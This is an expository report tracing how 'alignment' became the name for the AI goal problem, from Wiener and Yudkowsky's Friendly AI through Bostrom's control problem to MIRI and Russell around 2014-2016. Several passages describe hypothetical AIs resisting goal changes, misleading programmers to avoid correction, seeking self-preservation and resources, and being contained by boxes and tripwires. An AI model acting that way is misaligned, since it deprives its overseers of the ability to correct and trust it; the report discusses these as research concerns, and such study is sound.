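# How "alignment" became the name for the AI goal problem, and what the word assumes

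## What the problem was called before 2014

AI alignment is the usual name for the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. The name began to take hold only around 2014, but the problem is decades older and went by other names, so this report uses a neutral label, the goal problem. The problem involves a system that acts toward some end, and a target, which is whatever that end ought to match. Writers have proposed very different targets, including an operator's instructions, people's preferences, moral values and good outcomes. Each of the older names came with its own assumptions about the target and about what people must do to make a machine aim at it.

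### Wiener's warning, 1960

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), presented the goal problem to an audience of American scientists in December 1959. The journal *Science* printed the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener disputed the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it and so always stays under its maker's command. Checkers programs that learned were already evidence against it. They went over the record of past games and changed the weight they gave to pieces, mobility and other factors. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

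His plainest example of what might go wrong is a bottle factory whose owner has a program run it for maximum productivity. Bottles that nobody will buy pile up, and the owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The program has worked correctly and met its objective, but the owner wanted something else.

Wiener thought that such cases turn dangerous when people have told the machine only part of what they want and the machine works too fast for anyone to step in once they notice the gap. Then, he wrote, we had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He expected the same problem in war. People would have to train a machine for nuclear war on war games, because getting enough real experience would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the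 game differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points at the expense of the country's survival.

Wiener gave the problem no name, but he compared it to slavery. Owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent enough to help and obedient, and he thought these wishes contradicted each other: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He seems not to have doubted that there is a purpose people really desire, and he saw the difficulty as conveying it to the machine in time.

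In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good similarly argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote that proviso as an early hint of the risk, and they count nearly everything written on the subject before 2000 as speculation. They say that after 2000 writers began to model advanced AI as a rational agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected value. The first lasting name for the goal problem dates from the start of that period.

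### Friendly AI, 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to build advanced AI that would be safe. A year later, the institute published his near-book-length treatise, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). It used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term also referred to the study of how to build systems that act this way, and to the systems themselves.

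This definition covers any "set of external behaviors that a human would roughly call 'friendly'", whatever mechanism produces them. Yudkowsky did, however, rule out methods that work only while the AI is weak or only while it believes something false. He expected AI to pass the human level and go on improving, perhaps within weeks or hours, so he thought such methods would eventually fail.

An obvious objection is that people disagree about what is friendly. Yudkowsky replied that if 95% of the world's population can agree that an AI wiping out humanity would be bad, the programmers have something definite to aim for. They might still miss, he granted, "but at least the target exists". The language of targets is therefore older than the name "alignment". But agreement that extinction is bad only gives an AI an outcome to avoid, and doesn't settle which of the other outcomes it should pursue.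 Yudkowsky believed that people's judgements converge well beyond this minimum, and much of the treatise tries to explain how an AI could use that convergence.

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. Content is getting particular decisions right, acquisition is building an AI that can learn what is friendly, and structure is building one that wants to learn it. Most people who argued about machine morality argued about content. Yudkowsky thought they had the priorities backwards, because programmers would certainly make mistakes about content and an AI with a sound structure would help correct them.

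*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short companion article, illustrates what he meant by structure with a car factory. Suppose an AI's highest goal is to paint cars green, and it holds that goal to be correct by definition. The factory then switches to red. The AI predicts that if anyone changes its goal, it will paint fewer cars green, which is a loss by the only standard it has, so it resists the change. The article proposes that the AI instead treat its goals as probable, the way it treats its beliefs about the weather. It would derive them from what the programmers said and remain open to correction when the programmers find that they were wrong. Friendliness is then something outside the AI that the AI has hypotheses about.

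Yudkowsky's account of how AI could go wrong became more precise over the years. In the 2001 glossary, he said only that an otherwise Friendly AI might do harm through an error in its highest goals or a mistake about the world. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he separated the technical side of the work from the choice of "something nice to do with the AI". Suppose programmers train an AI on pictures of smiling people, hoping it will make people happy, and it fills the solar system with microscopic smiley faces. That is a technical failure, because the AI didn't acquire the goal the programmers intended. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, by contrast, robots take away people's liberty by shielding them from all pain and distress. The engineering succeeds, but the content of friendliness is wrong. Wiener's bottle factory is the same kind of failure, since the program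 did achieve maximum productivity.

By the time of Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the two kinds of failure had settled labels. A "philosophical failure" is choosing the wrong target, and a "technical failure" is wrongly assuming that a system will work in untested settings. The philosopher Colin Allen, whose reply appeared with the chapter, accepted the distinction as a rule of thumb but complained that it is about as useful to an engineer as "buy low, sell high" is to an investor.

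Outsiders often misunderstood Yudkowsky's idea. In ordinary speech "friendly" describes someone's temperament, and the treatise had to warn that the term did not mean copying the human instincts for friendship. *What is Friendly AI?* traces the wider misunderstanding to habit. People have only ever dealt with other people, who already have a nature, and films present AIs the same way. So they hear "Friendly AI" and think of a potentially hostile creature that somebody has to tame or win over. The article is instead about how to build an AI's nature in the first place.

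The name "Friendly AI" suggests a character, and Yudkowsky, as well as outsiders, pictured it as one. He wrote that the goal was a Martin Luther King, not a "lumbering robot", and that such an AI should equal or surpass anyone in history in philosophical matters. He explained why a good AI would stay good by comparing it to Gandhi, who was capable of choosing evil but had no reason to, given what he cared about. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a character needs guarding, and saw talk of "restraining AIs" and "controlling AIs", along with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, as examples of what he called the adversarial attitude. His maxim was that if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you have already lost.

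### Coherent extrapolated volition, 2004

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gave only a provisional account of what a Friendly AI would do. It would carry out people's requests and avoid causing them pain, death or alteration against their will. In 2004 Yudkowsky replaced this account with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

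The construction begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his volition, which is for box B because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

In other cases, supplying one missing fact is not enough, and the AI has to extrapolate. It takes a model of Fred's mind, adds what Fred does not know, and works out what he would then choose. Yudkowsky called this procedure the dynamic. It also models people as thinking faster and being more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. In truth he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow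 out of hating anyone. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. The dynamic must also model how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody's views develop in isolation.

Then the AI combines the results across all of humanity and looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. This is not a majority vote. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a firm and clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky named three reasons to distrust an extrapolation:

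- spread, when the result is unpredictable
- muddle, when it contradicts itself
- distance, when the present person would find it hard to understand

He wanted these to count more against steering humanity toward a particular future than against preventing a disaster. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should stop visibly and harmlessly.

The last step applies the procedure to itself. CEV is an "initial dynamic", whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". If people's extrapolated wishes favour another way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no such AI at all, the system rewrites itself accordingly or shuts down. Because of this, Yudkowsky changed his mind partway through the essay about fixed rules for how much agreement an action needs. Such rules might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt,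 so he reclassified them as features of a pleasant future that the initial dynamic didn't need.

What CEV names is a procedure for finding a target. It contains no list of values, and Yudkowsky gave an argument against lists. Write what humans care about, very roughly, as a sum:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a state of the world, and each term stands for one of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. The number 245 is only illustrative, and Yudkowsky granted that human minds do not run on such functions. Programmers who write ten commandments give the AI V₁ to V₁₀, approximations of the first ten terms. Some of these will be inaccurate, but the larger problem is that U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ are missing, so the AI will give up any amount of them for a small gain in the terms it has. Williamson's robots sacrifice liberty in this way. CEV avoids the omission by referring the AI to the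 minds that hold all the terms.

So nobody, including the programmers, has to know the target beforehand. The programmers still have to choose where the search starts, and Yudkowsky conceded this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Later critics doubted that the search would produce a single answer. Yudkowsky presented the scheme as unfinished and warned that he might scrap it within a year. Burden et al. describe it as more a design philosophy than a blueprint.

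### Bostrom's vocabulary, 2014

"Friendly AI" remained in use for more than a decade. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013) posted a record of an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, in which one participant still calls the institute's technical programme "Friendly AI research". The next terms to reach a wide readership came from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

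Bostrom's best-known example, which Burden et al. retell, is a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that meets the stated goal in a way nobody wanted. Asking for just a million paperclips does not obviously help, because the system can never be certain that it has counted correctly and may turn the planet into a machine for recounting them. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory on a larger scale, but Wiener's factory owner is merely slow, whereas the paperclip system has a reason to stop its owners from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

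Bostrom described the "control problem" in terms from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other interests. The sponsors of an AI project first face this difficulty with the people they hire, and ordinary management can deal with it. The project then faces it again with the superintelligent system it has built, where ordinary management is no use. The control problem is this second difficulty, of keeping the system from acting against its makers' interests.

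*Superintelligence* sorts the possible answers into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do. Its makers might confine it in a box with few channels to the outside, arrange incentives for good conduct, keep its abilities low, or install tripwires that switch it off at signs of danger. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Its makers might write the goals down directly, restrict the system to modest ambitions, start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure by which the system finds out what standard to follow. Bostrom called this last approach indirect normativity, and CEV was his main example. He thought that capability control was a temporary aid at best, and that anyone who does not plan to keep a superintelligence locked up forever has to solve motivation selection.

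"Control problem" suggests an adversary to restrain. That fits boxes and tripwires well, but it fits motivation selection badly, because a system with the right motives would not need restraining. In motivation selection, Bostrom's programme comes close to what Yudkowsky meant in 2001 by building a nature, though Yudkowsky had treated "controlling AIs" as the phrase that leads people astray. Their different names for the task make their disagreement about what to build look larger than it was.

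Bostrom called one part of motivation selection the value-loading problem, meaning how to get human values into an AI as its own final goals. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to define happiness, eventually in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory, and dictionaries don't define words at that level. Waiting until the AI is clever enough to understand the word unaided is also risky, because by then it may have other goals and defend them, like the AI that paints cars green.

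One method Bostrom considered was value learning, which he illustrated with a sealed envelope. People write a description of their values and seal it in the envelope, and the AI has the goal of realising whatever values it describes. The AI does not know the contents at first, so it gathers evidence about them and acts on its best estimate, while its goal stays the same.

"Loading" suggests that the values exist beforehand and should arrive unchanged, as in the envelope example. It also suggests that how to transfer values is a separate question from which values to transfer. Bostrom treated the two separately, leaving the choice of values to the following chapter, where he discussed CEV at length as one way for an AI to work out what the values are.

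## Earlier senses of "alignment" and what each assumes

Yudkowsky and Bostrom coined "Friendly AI" and "value loading" for the goal problem. "Alignment" was an ordinary word long before anyone applied it to AI, and mechanics, sociologists and economists had used it in somewhat different senses.

### Lines, marks and sides

English took "align" from the French *aligner*, which joins a prefix meaning "to" with *ligne*, "line". Merriam-Webster's *Align* and *Alignment* date the verb to about 1693 and the noun to 1742, but Quword's *align* has the verb as early as the fifteenth century, describing wolves and dogs mating. The noun's early uses mostly concerned physical lines. Soldiers, for example, called a battalion's position when drawn up in line its alignment.

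The mechanical sense grew out of this. A mechanic who aligns a car's wheels adjusts their angles to the values the manufacturer specified, and a technician who aligns a telescope's lenses brings them onto a common axis. The specified values depend on what people want from the car, and racing teams sometimes choose different ones. Once the values are chosen, the mechanic can measure how far off each wheel is, and adjusting the wheel doesn't change the specification. Merriam-Webster defines the noun more loosely, as "the proper adjustment of parts in relation to each other". This definition covers the shafts of a motor and a pump, which have to line up within some tolerance, and it doesn't specify which shaft should move.

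"Alignment" can also mean pointing something at a mark. Nineteenth-century stargazers used the word for drawing an imaginary line through two stars they knew and extending it to the one they were looking for. The same error in angle causes a larger miss at a greater distance. A gun aimed one degree off misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres and about 17 metres at a kilometre. The people who promoted "alignment" as a name for the goal problem later explained it with a similar image.

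In politics, to align is to take a side. Merriam-Webster's example is a man who "aligned himself with the protesters", and Quword dates the use in international politics to 1934. The role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons made this sense familiar to millions of players. The linguist Mark Liberman describes the game's alignment system in *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on Language Log. In the original 1974 game, each character was lawful, neutral or chaotic. Two years later Gary Gygax, one of the game's creators, added a second scale from good to evil, which made nine combinations. Robin Hood, for example, is chaotic good, and a tyrant may be lawful evil.

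A reader's comment on Liberman's next post traces the term to Chainmail, an earlier wargame in which the forces of Law fought the forces of Chaos. A creature's alignment was the army it would fight for. Having an alignment therefore did not imply being good, since a tyrant has one just as Robin Hood does. Recent editions of Dungeons & Dragons call a shark "unaligned" because it acts on instinct and takes no side, whereas in discussions of AI the word is a warning. Liberman suspects that the game helped the word spread, but his only evidence is the game's wide influence on popular culture.

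### People fitting their conduct to one another

*Aligning Actions*, a 1976 paper by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, describes what people do when something goes wrong in an encounter. They apologise, explain their motives, disclaim a bad impression in advance or propose another way of seeing the situation. Stokes and Hewitt called all of these aligning actions, and they openly treated alignment as a metaphor with two meanings. Liberman quotes the paper at length in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*.

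In the first sense of "alignment", people adjust their actions to one another so they can do something together. When two people carry a sofa through a doorway, each turns, waits or lifts according to what the other is doing, and neither has a fixed path that the other must match.

The second meaning concerns a gap between what people do and what their culture leads others to expect. Suppose a guest arrives an hour late for dinner and says the train broke down. The guest is still an hour late, but if the hosts accept the explanation, the evening can go on and everyone still agrees that guests should be punctual.

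Liberman thinks this second meaning is "exactly what is now meant by alignment" in discussions of AI. Both uses involve comparing conduct with a standard and looking for a gap, but they differ in how the gap is closed. Aligning actions are mostly talk, and they can succeed without changing the conduct because they change how other people judge it. Developers of AI want to change the conduct itself. Nobody would call a chatbot aligned if it gave a harmful answer every day, even if it was good at aligning actions and apologised convincingly each time.

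Dellwing (2015), in *Resisting Alignment*, objected that most work on this kind of alignment assumes an existing order, which explanations and apologies then restore. Dellwing argued that people often resist when others try to bring them into line, and that they use such attempts to fight over power and status. In this account, participants negotiate even who is responsible for an act.

The psychological senses in the dictionaries are close to the sociological ones. Dictionary.com's entry for *alignment* includes both harmonising aims within a group and matching one's thoughts or behaviour to another person's.

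### Matching an agent to a principal

Economists use "alignment" for a problem of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives examples such as shareholders and a chief executive, or a homeowner and an estate agent. The executive may spend profits on bonuses for senior managers when the shareholders would prefer dividends. Bostrom borrowed the terms "principal" and "agent" for the control problem.

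A conflict of aims causes difficulty only when the agent also knows or does things that the principal cannot see. The same essay cites a result from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that if neither side has private information, the principal can offer a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done. The essay calls the difficulty a value-alignment problem, but the usual remedy in economics leaves the agent's values alone. The principal changes the pay instead, so that an executive who still cares mostly about money earns more by serving the shareholders.

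How well pay can do this depends on what the principal is able to measure. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, takes from a 2002 paper by the economist George Baker a distinction between the "scale" of a performance measure and its "alignment". A simple model shows the difference. Let the list of numbers *a* stand for the agent's effort on each of several tasks. Let *f* stand for what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal, and *g* for how much it raises the performance measure:

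value to the principal = f · a

performance measure = g · a

Suppose the agent gets a bonus of *b* for each point on the measure, and effort costs the agent ½|a|². The agent then does best by choosing a = bg. A larger bonus makes the agent work harder in the direction of *g*, but no bonus turns that direction towards *f*. Misalignment in this model is literally an angle, as it is with car wheels. If θ is the angle between *f* and *g*, the best possible bonus achieves only cos²θ of the gain that a perfect measure would allow, which is a quarter at 60 degrees and nothing at 90 degrees.

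Hadfield-Menell also notes in the slides where the comparison with AI fails. Human principals and agents are misaligned from the start because people have different objectives. With a machine, misalignment comes mainly from extrapolating from the cases its designers considered to other cases. *Incomplete Contracts* explains this in terms of the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. A system is built or trained to make that number as large as possible, but the designer may write a reward function that is accurate for the circumstances they considered and wrong for the rest.

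### "User-agent value alignment", 2002

Shapiro and Shachter (2002) applied the economists' problem to software agents in *User-agent value alignment*, twelve years before *Superintelligence* appeared, and called it value alignment. They began with a principal who wants to use suitable incentives to motivate an agent with different values. They added that when the principal is a person and the agent is a machine, the two lack a "common problem frame", because the machine can perceive and do only a limited set of things. A passenger may care about comfort, but a program that drives a car registers only such things as speeds, distances and lane changes.

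Shapiro and Shachter set out conditions that are necessary for trust between such different parties. They showed that it is always possible to create these conditions, with a constructive proof, meaning one that gives a method for doing so. They ended with distinctions that let the user rank how well various agents can be expected to behave. The setting was AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, a symposium whose other papers included one on a driver-assistance system and one on learning in primates. (AAAI is the main American association for AI research.)

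A year later, Shapiro and Gervasio summarised the argument in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* and named the conditions. Structural value alignment holds when the agent can affect the user's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for the user) only through features that the agent also cares about. This makes possible functional value alignment, which holds when the agent always chooses the action that the user would prefer.

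Let *x* be a situation as the agent perceives it, and let *y* be the corresponding situation in the terms that matter to the user. The designer asks the user to assess such situations, and sets the agent's reward for *x* equal to the utility that the user expects when the agent perceives *x*:

R(x) = E[U(y) | x]

Suppose the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. Structural alignment means that once *x* is known, the action has no further effect on the user's utility. The average of R over the situations an action may produce is therefore the user's expected utility for that action, so the agent and the user rank the actions in the same order.

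This is always possible because the designer can let *x* include everything the agent perceives and does. No side effect of an action can then bypass *x*, since the action is part of *x*. But the number of assessments "can become quite large", as Shapiro and Gervasio admitted. Designers can reduce it by finding good surrogates, which are features the agent can detect that stand in for what the user cares about. For example, lane changes might be a surrogate for a passenger's queasiness.

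Shapiro and Gervasio called the result the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can for the user, and the user knows this before the agent starts learning from its environment. The guarantee covers the agent's aims, but the agent may still have few abilities.

An experiment in the same paper, though meant to make a different point, shows what goes wrong when a reward leaves something out. The researchers gave four simulated cars the same driving program but different reward functions, and ran them on a three-lane freeway with several hundred other vehicles. The "goldfish driver", named for an imaginary fishbowl in its luggage, lost reward for every manoeuvre. It learned to make few lane changes, but it also followed other cars more closely than the other three did, because a driver who avoids changing speed tends to creep up on the car in front. Its reward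 did not include following distance, so a passenger who disliked tailgating as well as sudden movements would not have had structural alignment with this car. The reckless driver gained reward for near misses but still could not run into the car ahead, because the driving program braked before the reward could affect any choice. This fixed limit prevented the worst outcome, much as in Bostrom's capability control.

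The proof is sound, but it assumes a single user who has a utility function, can report it for any situation the agent might perceive, and does not later change it. Wiener and Yudkowsky had worried about what happens when people can describe only part of what they want, a case these assumptions exclude.

In 2004, a paper at another symposium, AAAI's *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation*, turned the goal of "aligning agent held objective functions with human utility" into a method for building agents. It treated the risk of autonomous systems as a communication problem, on the view that an agent with a better representation of the user's interests would not make choices with unintended effects. The preface to the symposium's papers raised a difficulty for any such method, which is that people's preferences and needs will change while a system operates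 for a long time, and even the high-level goals may shift. An agent that learned the user's utility only at the start would gradually go out of date.

Nobody has shown that either paper influenced the people who began to call the goal problem "alignment" around 2014. The wording is very similar, but the word was common enough that several groups could have chosen it independently.

### How common the word already was

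Liberman's first Language Log post gives rough figures for this. He searched Google's index of research publications for "alignment" in five-year periods, and also for "results", to allow for the growth of the index. From 1970 to 1974, "alignment" had 19,000 hits and "results" had 200,000, or about one to ten. From 2010 to 2014, "alignment" was the more frequent, with 1.22 million hits to 760,000. From 2020 to 2024 it was again the less frequent, with 967,000 hits to 1.8 million.

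These counts come from a quick scan of search totals and include every use of "alignment", such as the alignment of DNA sequences in biology. The peak is also exaggerated, because hits for the comparison word, "results", fell by about a tenth just as "alignment" reached its peak. The long rise came before most of the AI usage, so AI researchers cannot have caused it. The counts are a poor measure of AI usage, since "alignment" declined relative to "results" after 2014, when the new sense was spreading.

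The figures fit Liberman's guess that Yudkowsky took "alignment" as a normal part of intellectual language. Liberman looked quickly through Yudkowsky's publications and found no reference to the sociologists.

### Aligned with what?

In all of these senses, "aligned" describes a relation between two things. A wheel is aligned with a specification, a senator with a party, and an executive's pay with the shareholders' interests. A sentence that calls something aligned is incomplete, like "Anna is taller", unless it names what the thing is aligned with. "Friendly" is easier to use alone, because it sounds like a trait a machine could have by itself.

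People who talk about AI alignment often don't say what the AI should be aligned with, and they don't all have the same thing in mind. Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017) reports that when its author pressed AI researchers on what they meant by "value-aligned AI", they typically said they meant the user's values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, by contrast, had spoken of the values of the human race. A system that helps its user cheat other people could be aligned in the researchers' sense but badly misaligned in Russell's.

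In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects to asking whether a system is aligned "in the abstract" and would instead ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. "Enough" makes alignment a matter of degree, so the question needs a standard of acceptable fit, like a mechanic's tolerances, as well as something for the system to be aligned with.

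Saying what a system should be aligned with does not always make the goal much clearer. A call for papers for AAAI's 2026 conference, which prompted Liberman's first post, invites work on systems whose goals are "aligned with human values". It later includes the question of how to model "a diverse set of human preferences" and align systems to those. Values and preferences may differ, and a diverse set of either may contain conflicts.

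### Five assumptions

Wheel alignment is a convenient model because five things about it are settled. The specification exists independently of the adjusting, there is only one for each car and purpose, and it stays fixed while the mechanic works. Only the wheel is adjusted, and gauges measure how far it deviates. When the word is applied to AI, with the system as the wheel and its target as the specification, these five facts become assumptions. The older senses of the word differ in how many of them they make.

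| Sense | Target exists independently | Only one target | Target holds still | Only one side is adjusted | Deviation can be measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing a part to a reference line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pointing something at a mark | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Taking a side | Yes | No | No | Not always | No |
| People fitting their acts to one another | No | No | No | No | No |
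| Fitting conduct to a culture | Yes | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| Matching incentives to a principal's aims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

Some of these entries are open to argument. Pointing requires a mark, but the mark can move, as when a gunner tracks a ship. Taking a side presupposes at least two sides, and parties change their positions while their supporters stay loyal. The entries for incentives describe the textbook model, with a single principal whose aims do not change during the contract. Shapiro and Shachter's users are like this too. Real principals are often groups, such as shareholders who disagree. Even the textbook principal can only partly measure deviation, because some of what the agent knows or does is hidden.

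The sociological senses are the furthest from the mechanical one. In the sofa example, both people adjust, and their adjustments determine the path they take. In the late-guest example, the guest is expected to be punctual, but the hosts also adjust when they decide that a broken-down train is a good enough excuse. This older usage is a precedent for recent proposals that people and AI systems should adjust to each other, even if those proposals didn't draw on it.

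The word alone therefore doesn't commit anyone to a fixed target. Its origin in "line" is weak evidence, since a senator can align with a party without thinking of a straight line. Prepositions are slightly better evidence. People align "with" a friend, a cause or a specification, but "aligned to", which the AAAI call also uses, fits a reference line or a mark much better than it fits a friend. Stronger evidence has to come from how AI researchers explained the word when they chose it, and from what their formal models assume.

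## How the new name was chosen, 2014 to 2017

MIRI and Stuart Russell, both in Berkeley, California, began to call the goal problem "alignment" in the autumn of 2014. Russell is a professor of computer science and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Several people have since given conflicting accounts of how it happened, so it helps to begin with what people wrote at the time.

### October to December 2014

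On 18 October 2014 MIRI released a paper on how to build an AI that lets its makers correct it. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), described this as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research", so the institute was still using Yudkowsky's term from 2001.

*Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), starts with an agent that maximises a utility function U but learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Like Yudkowsky's AI that paints cars green, the agent has a reason to resist being switched to U*. Programmers might add a penalty to U for deceiving them, but the agent would still gain by making them believe that U and U* are the same, so it would look for a way to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues argued that if the agent has a reason even to look for one, its interests "aren't aligned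 with the programmers'". A little later they wished for a system "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations".

In these passages "aligned" is an ordinary adjective that could also describe two business partners. But the word already covers what the agent is trying to do as well as what it does. If the penalties worked, the agent would behave well without being aligned.

MIRI was drafting a research agenda at the same time. According to Rob Bensinger, who worked there, the drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The drafters had already written about a system "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the change.

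Russell posted his comment on the website Edge during the same weeks, in reply to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay dated 14 November. Lanier argued that the fear of AI taking over is a new form of religion. He thought people should instead worry about any device that can do physical harm, such as a cheap assassination drone, whether teenagers or an algorithm direct it.

Russell answered that the worry concerns "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not machine consciousness. The quality of a decision depends on a utility function, presumably specified by a human designer. He saw two problems. The utility function may not be "perfectly aligned" with humanity's values, which are hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and acquire resources, because both help it do its task. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford,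 reproduced the argument on its own site as a description of its position.

Russell's next point resembles Yudkowsky's 2004 argument against lists of values. If a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. For example, if a system divides 100 hours of work between growing food and cleaning a river, and its objective counts only the food, it will spend all 100 hours on food and none on the river. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

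His remedy was to change the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He added that people would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems if those systems were to work among humans. He did not introduce or define the phrase.

The date of Russell's comment is uncertain. 14 November is the date of Lanier's essay, and one reader regretted that Russell's reply had appeared much later than the others. The comment could have appeared before or after 20 November, by which time MIRI's drafts had already changed. It therefore does not prove that MIRI took the word from Russell, but it does show that both used it at about the same time.

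In an online discussion of the comment, one reader thought that companies would care little about an institute concerned with the friendliness of AI, but might well pay for one that worked on preserving an AI's goals while it modified itself, even if the research was identical. The reader called this "just a branding suggestion". In an exchange that critics and defenders would repeat for years, another reader objected that people's values diverge, so no AI could be aligned with everyone's, and a third replied that an AI could still serve some combination of those values reasonably well.

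MIRI published the finished agenda on 23 December. In it Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, defined the new word. A smarter-than-human system is "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They divided the work into three questions:

- how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given
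- how to specify beneficial goals formally
- how to make sure the agent helps its programmers to improve it, since the first version will contain mistakes

Four of the agenda's six research topics belong to the first question. Soares and Fallenstein used "alignable in the first place" to describe an agent design that reliably pursues the goals it is given, so someone could build an alignable system before deciding what to align it with. They also used "alignment" as a noun by itself when they recommended working on "issues relevant to alignment" that ordinary AI research would neglect.

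### From "aligned" to "AI alignment"

Over the next two years Russell kept the longer phrase. In April 2015 the interviewer for Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* asked him what "provably aligned" meant, so readers of a science magazine evidently could not yet be expected to know the phrase. In another essay for Edge, Russell called research on value alignment well worth pursuing and suggested a method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the behaviour. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns to help serve what its owner values, without coming to want coffee itself.

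Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 with a grant of more than $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. At the time, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, listed "value alignment" among the centre's main subjects.

MIRI's shorter form is harder to date. The fullest explanation of it, and the usual reference, is Yudkowsky (2015), *AI alignment*, a page he wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He created the page in March 2015 and kept editing it until January 2017, so any particular sentence could have been written at any time in that period. The page lists surrounding pages with labels such as "Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)" and "Researchers in value alignment theory". Apparently the site began with Russell's phrase, and Yudkowsky later dropped "value" from the main page without relabelling the others.

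"AI alignment" seems to date from about 2016 as the name of a field. Yudkowsky used it in the title of a talk at Stanford in May 2016, *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*. In July MIRI followed with a second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It was about systems that learn from data, whereas the first agenda was about the theory of ideal agents. In it, Taylor et al. (2016) discussed techniques to "align ML systems with their designers' intentions", and warned that a technique is not good enough if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. The 2014 definition had referred to human interests, which can differ from designers' intentions.

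MIRI renamed the 2014 agenda on 15 July 2016 so that people could tell it apart from the second one, according to *Revisions*, its list of papers edited since publication. The agenda became *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and its chapter on "The Value Learning Problem" became "Value Specification". People who later searched for the first use of "alignment" found a 2014 paper with a 2016 title, and one of them thought the original had vanished from the internet until someone posted a link to it.

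Some people who worked on the goal problem in 2016 did not call it alignment. In June, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a widely read list of practical research problems. The paper is about "accidents", which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Some of these accidents come from having the wrong objective function, which is Russell's Midas problem, described without the word "aligned".

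One of the co-authors, Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, had a third name for the subject, "AI control". He wrote a blog about it, and used the term to mean roughly ensuring that AI systems try to do the right thing and don't competently pursue the wrong one. In *Scalable AI control*, on Arbital, he looked for control techniques that would keep working as systems became more capable. He thought this idea would be more widely acceptable than "the superintelligence control problem" or "omni-safety".

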